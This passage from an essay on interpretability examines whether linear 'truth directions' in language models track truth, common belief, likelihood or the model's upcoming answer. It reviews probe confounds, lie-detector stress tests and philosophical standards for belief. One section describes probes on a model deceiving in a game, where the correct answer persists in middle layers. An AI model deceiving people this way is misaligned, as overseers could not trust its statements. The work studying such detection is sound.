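where *c* is an average activation, **g** is a general truth direction and **k** is a direction whose meaning depends on whether the statement is negated. If all the training statements are affirmative, *p* is always 1, and the best direction for telling true from false is **g** + **k**. For negated statements, the activations differ along **g** − **k** instead.

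Suppose **g** and **k** are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 1.5. The probe's score is *t*(1 + 2.25) = 3.25*t* for an affirmative statement and *t*(1 − 2.25) = −1.25*t* for a negated one, so the probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

The product *tp* also suggests what such a probe was partly detecting. It is +1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated). So **k** tracks whether Paris and France belong together, whatever the sentence says about them. Training on affirmative statements alone cannot distinguish this content from truth, but adding negated statements can, which is how Bürger and colleagues found **g**. Tiwari and colleagues removed **g** from Gemma, which changed some of its answers.

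### Labels that always go together

The same kind of confusion can arise without negation. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probes were right every time, but each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, and a probe for the benchmark was also right every time. The researchers then used regression to remove from the activations whatever could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. The probes' accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation between the kinds of reasoning came entirely from format.

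This claim is too strong. In the data, the benchmark label and the reasoning label always coincide, so removing the first also removes the second. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had a separate code for deduction. In a steering test, five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the supposed reasoning directions, which is weak evidence against a causal role. Nobody can tell format from reasoning with these data. A better experiment would use several kinds of reasoning within one format.

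For truth probes, this problem involves several properties at once. In a list of plain facts and plain falsehoods, the true statements are also the ones that most people believe, that people are likely to write, and that a model will answer "true" to when asked. These four properties can combine in sixteen ways, but nearly every statement in such a list has either all four or none. Separating any two of them requires its own set of inputs, in which one property is present and the other is absent.

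| Contents to separate | Inputs on which they differ |
|---|---|
| True; widely believed | Popular misconceptions, such as that people use only a tenth of their brains |
| True; likely to be asserted | The next line of a fairy tale, which is likely but false |
| True; about to get the answer "true" | Simple facts, with an instruction to answer incorrectly |
| Widely believed; likely to be asserted | Things too obvious to write down, such as that a spoon weighs less than a bus |
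| Widely believed; about to get the answer "true" | Misconceptions that the model corrects when someone asks about them |
| Likely to be asserted; about to get the answer "true" | Familiar sayings, with the words "true" and "false" swapped in the instructions |

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) runs tests of this sort, using statements whose correctness conflicts with their likelihood, an assigned persona's beliefs, or the instructions. It measures how often a probe ranks a correct item above an incorrect one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A truth probe built like those of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues scored between 0.070 and 0.982. At 0.070, the probe ranked the incorrect item higher 93% of the time. It would have scored about 0.5 if it had detected nothing relevant, so on those inputs it must have been responding to something that ran opposite to the truth.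 As a remedy, the paper proposes training probes on elementary facts where the instructions conflict with the correct answer.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines whether a probe tracks the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. If the model is truthful in every training example, the two are always the same, and the probe could be tracking either. In a game where the model sometimes had to deceive, probes fitted to its truthful turns still tracked the correct answer in the middle layers on deceptive turns, and reversed only in later layers. A single label for the probe would therefore be wrong in some layers, because "true" suits the middle layers and "about to be my answer" suits the later ones. The paper recommends fitting probes to both truthful and deceptive examples, and varying which output word goes with which answer.

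The evidence on truth and common belief is thinner. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted one probe to truth and another to whether people of a past era believed a falsehood. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that the truth probe was not simply detecting what people of that era believed. But the paper allows that this probe may track coherence or likelihood. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that researchers have found as consistency with most of the examples in the training data. If so, a truth probe could classify a popular misconception as true.

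Some statements are neither true nor false, or at least the model has learned nothing that would settle them. A probe with two labels still has to classify them as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third label for them, and finds that common linear classifiers do not capture reliable directions for truth. It counts a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned supports the statement strongly enough. Such support is yet another content a feature could have, distinct from truth, because a model can have strong support for something false.

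It is also unclear how general these directions are. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that only some language models have a consistent truth direction, depending on how capable they are. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction varies with the layer and with whether the prompt asks the model to judge correctness. Asking can make a probe transfer better to factual questions. The request may bring out a representation of truth, or it may make the model prepare an answer that the probe then reads.

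### What a belief would require

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions for an internal state to be like a belief:

- **Accuracy.** It should be right about most things that we would expect the model to have learned.
- **Coherence.** It should fit together logically, so that a statement and its negation do not both come out true.
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across subjects.
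- **Use.** The model should rely on it in producing its output.

The directions for the states of the Othello squares do well on accuracy and use, and the same directions work throughout a game, though less well towards the end. Truth directions are accurate on plain facts, and including negated statements in the training data makes them more coherent. They do worst on uniformity, because results depend heavily on the layer, the prompt and the model. Tiwari and colleagues' result only partly supports use, since most answers did not change after the removal.

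These conditions don't fully determine what a direction represents. A direction for "widely believed" could be accurate on most subjects, fairly coherent, uniform and used by the network. It would fail only on misconceptions, which are a small part of most test sets. Tests of accuracy therefore have to include cases where "true" and "widely believed" give different answers.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes to propositions, which helps to identify what is still missing. A system can represent the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. It can also represent the proposition that the bridge is large, which can be true or false, and it can believe that proposition, want it to be true or merely suppose it. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a system that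 represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". The same proposition could also be a system's goal or its prediction, with very different results.

Most features that researchers find with sparse autoencoders are candidates for concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. When researchers set this feature to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet generated text claiming to be the bridge. The feature contributed the reference to the bridge, but producing a first-person claim to be the bridge required more than that feature.

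The states of the Othello squares come closer to propositions. Each square has its own directions, so an activation can stand for "E6 is mine", which is either true or false of the position. Chalmers is willing to count map-like states of this kind, even though they lack the structure of sentences. But the experiments show little sign of distinct attitudes. After an edit, the model predicts moves for a board that doesn't exist, and the experiments don't show whether it treats that board as real or only works out what would follow from it. There may be no difference between the two in a system that only predicts moves.

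A truth direction gets its proposition from the statement in the prompt. It could stand for the concept of truth, applied to that statement, or it could mark the model's acceptance of the statement. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the sentence that says so falls on the true side. If the direction means "true", it misrepresents the sentence, and the model needs a better representation of truth. If it marks acceptance, it is accurate, and the model instead needs to be corrected about Australia's capital.

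To find out which it is, researchers could test whether moving a statement along the direction affects reasoning that never mentions truth. A model that accepts that Sydney is the capital should send a visitor to Sydney to see the parliament. They could also ask the model to suppose that Sydney is the capital. It should then reason as if this were so, but the statement's position along a direction that marks acceptance should not change. The distinction would matter for Chalmers's larger aim of keeping a running log of an AI system's attitudes, because a list of sentences that the model recognises as true would not be such a log.

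### How the accounts divide

On a training-function account, the arguments about whether a "Paris" feature is about text or the city also apply to the truth direction. Pre-training would favour a state that tracks agreement with most of the text, and fine-tuning might shift its function towards tracking what raters believe or what is true. None of the truth-direction experiments described here varied the rewards to test this.

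On Williams's account, a direction has the function of tracking the truth if doing so helps the model give people facts. If people use the same model to write fiction, the direction might contribute by tracking what is true in the story. Attaching a probe to the model as a lie detector doesn't settle which function the direction has, because that gives a purpose to the probe and not necessarily to the direction it reads. The Othello case is simpler because Li and colleagues designed their model to predict legal moves, even if they only wanted to study it, and the states of the squares contribute to those predictions.

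| Account | "The Othello model represents the board" | "Language models have a direction for truth" |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Yes, but it equally represents disc colours and the list of moves. Evidence: probes. | Yes for plain facts, but equally for what is believed, likely or about to be answered. Evidence: probes. |
| Causal-role | Yes, as "mine", "yours" and "empty" for each square. Evidence: edits that change the legal moves. | It grants a state that affects "true" and "false" answers. Which of the rival contents it has is open. |
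| Training-function | Yes for the model trained on random games, where the squares explain success. "Board" and "moves so far" remain tied. | Probably "agrees with most of the text" after pre-training. Evidence from varied training is missing. |
| Deployment-function | Yes, as long as people intend the model to produce legal moves. | "True" where people want facts and the direction helps to supply them. Other uses could give other contents. |
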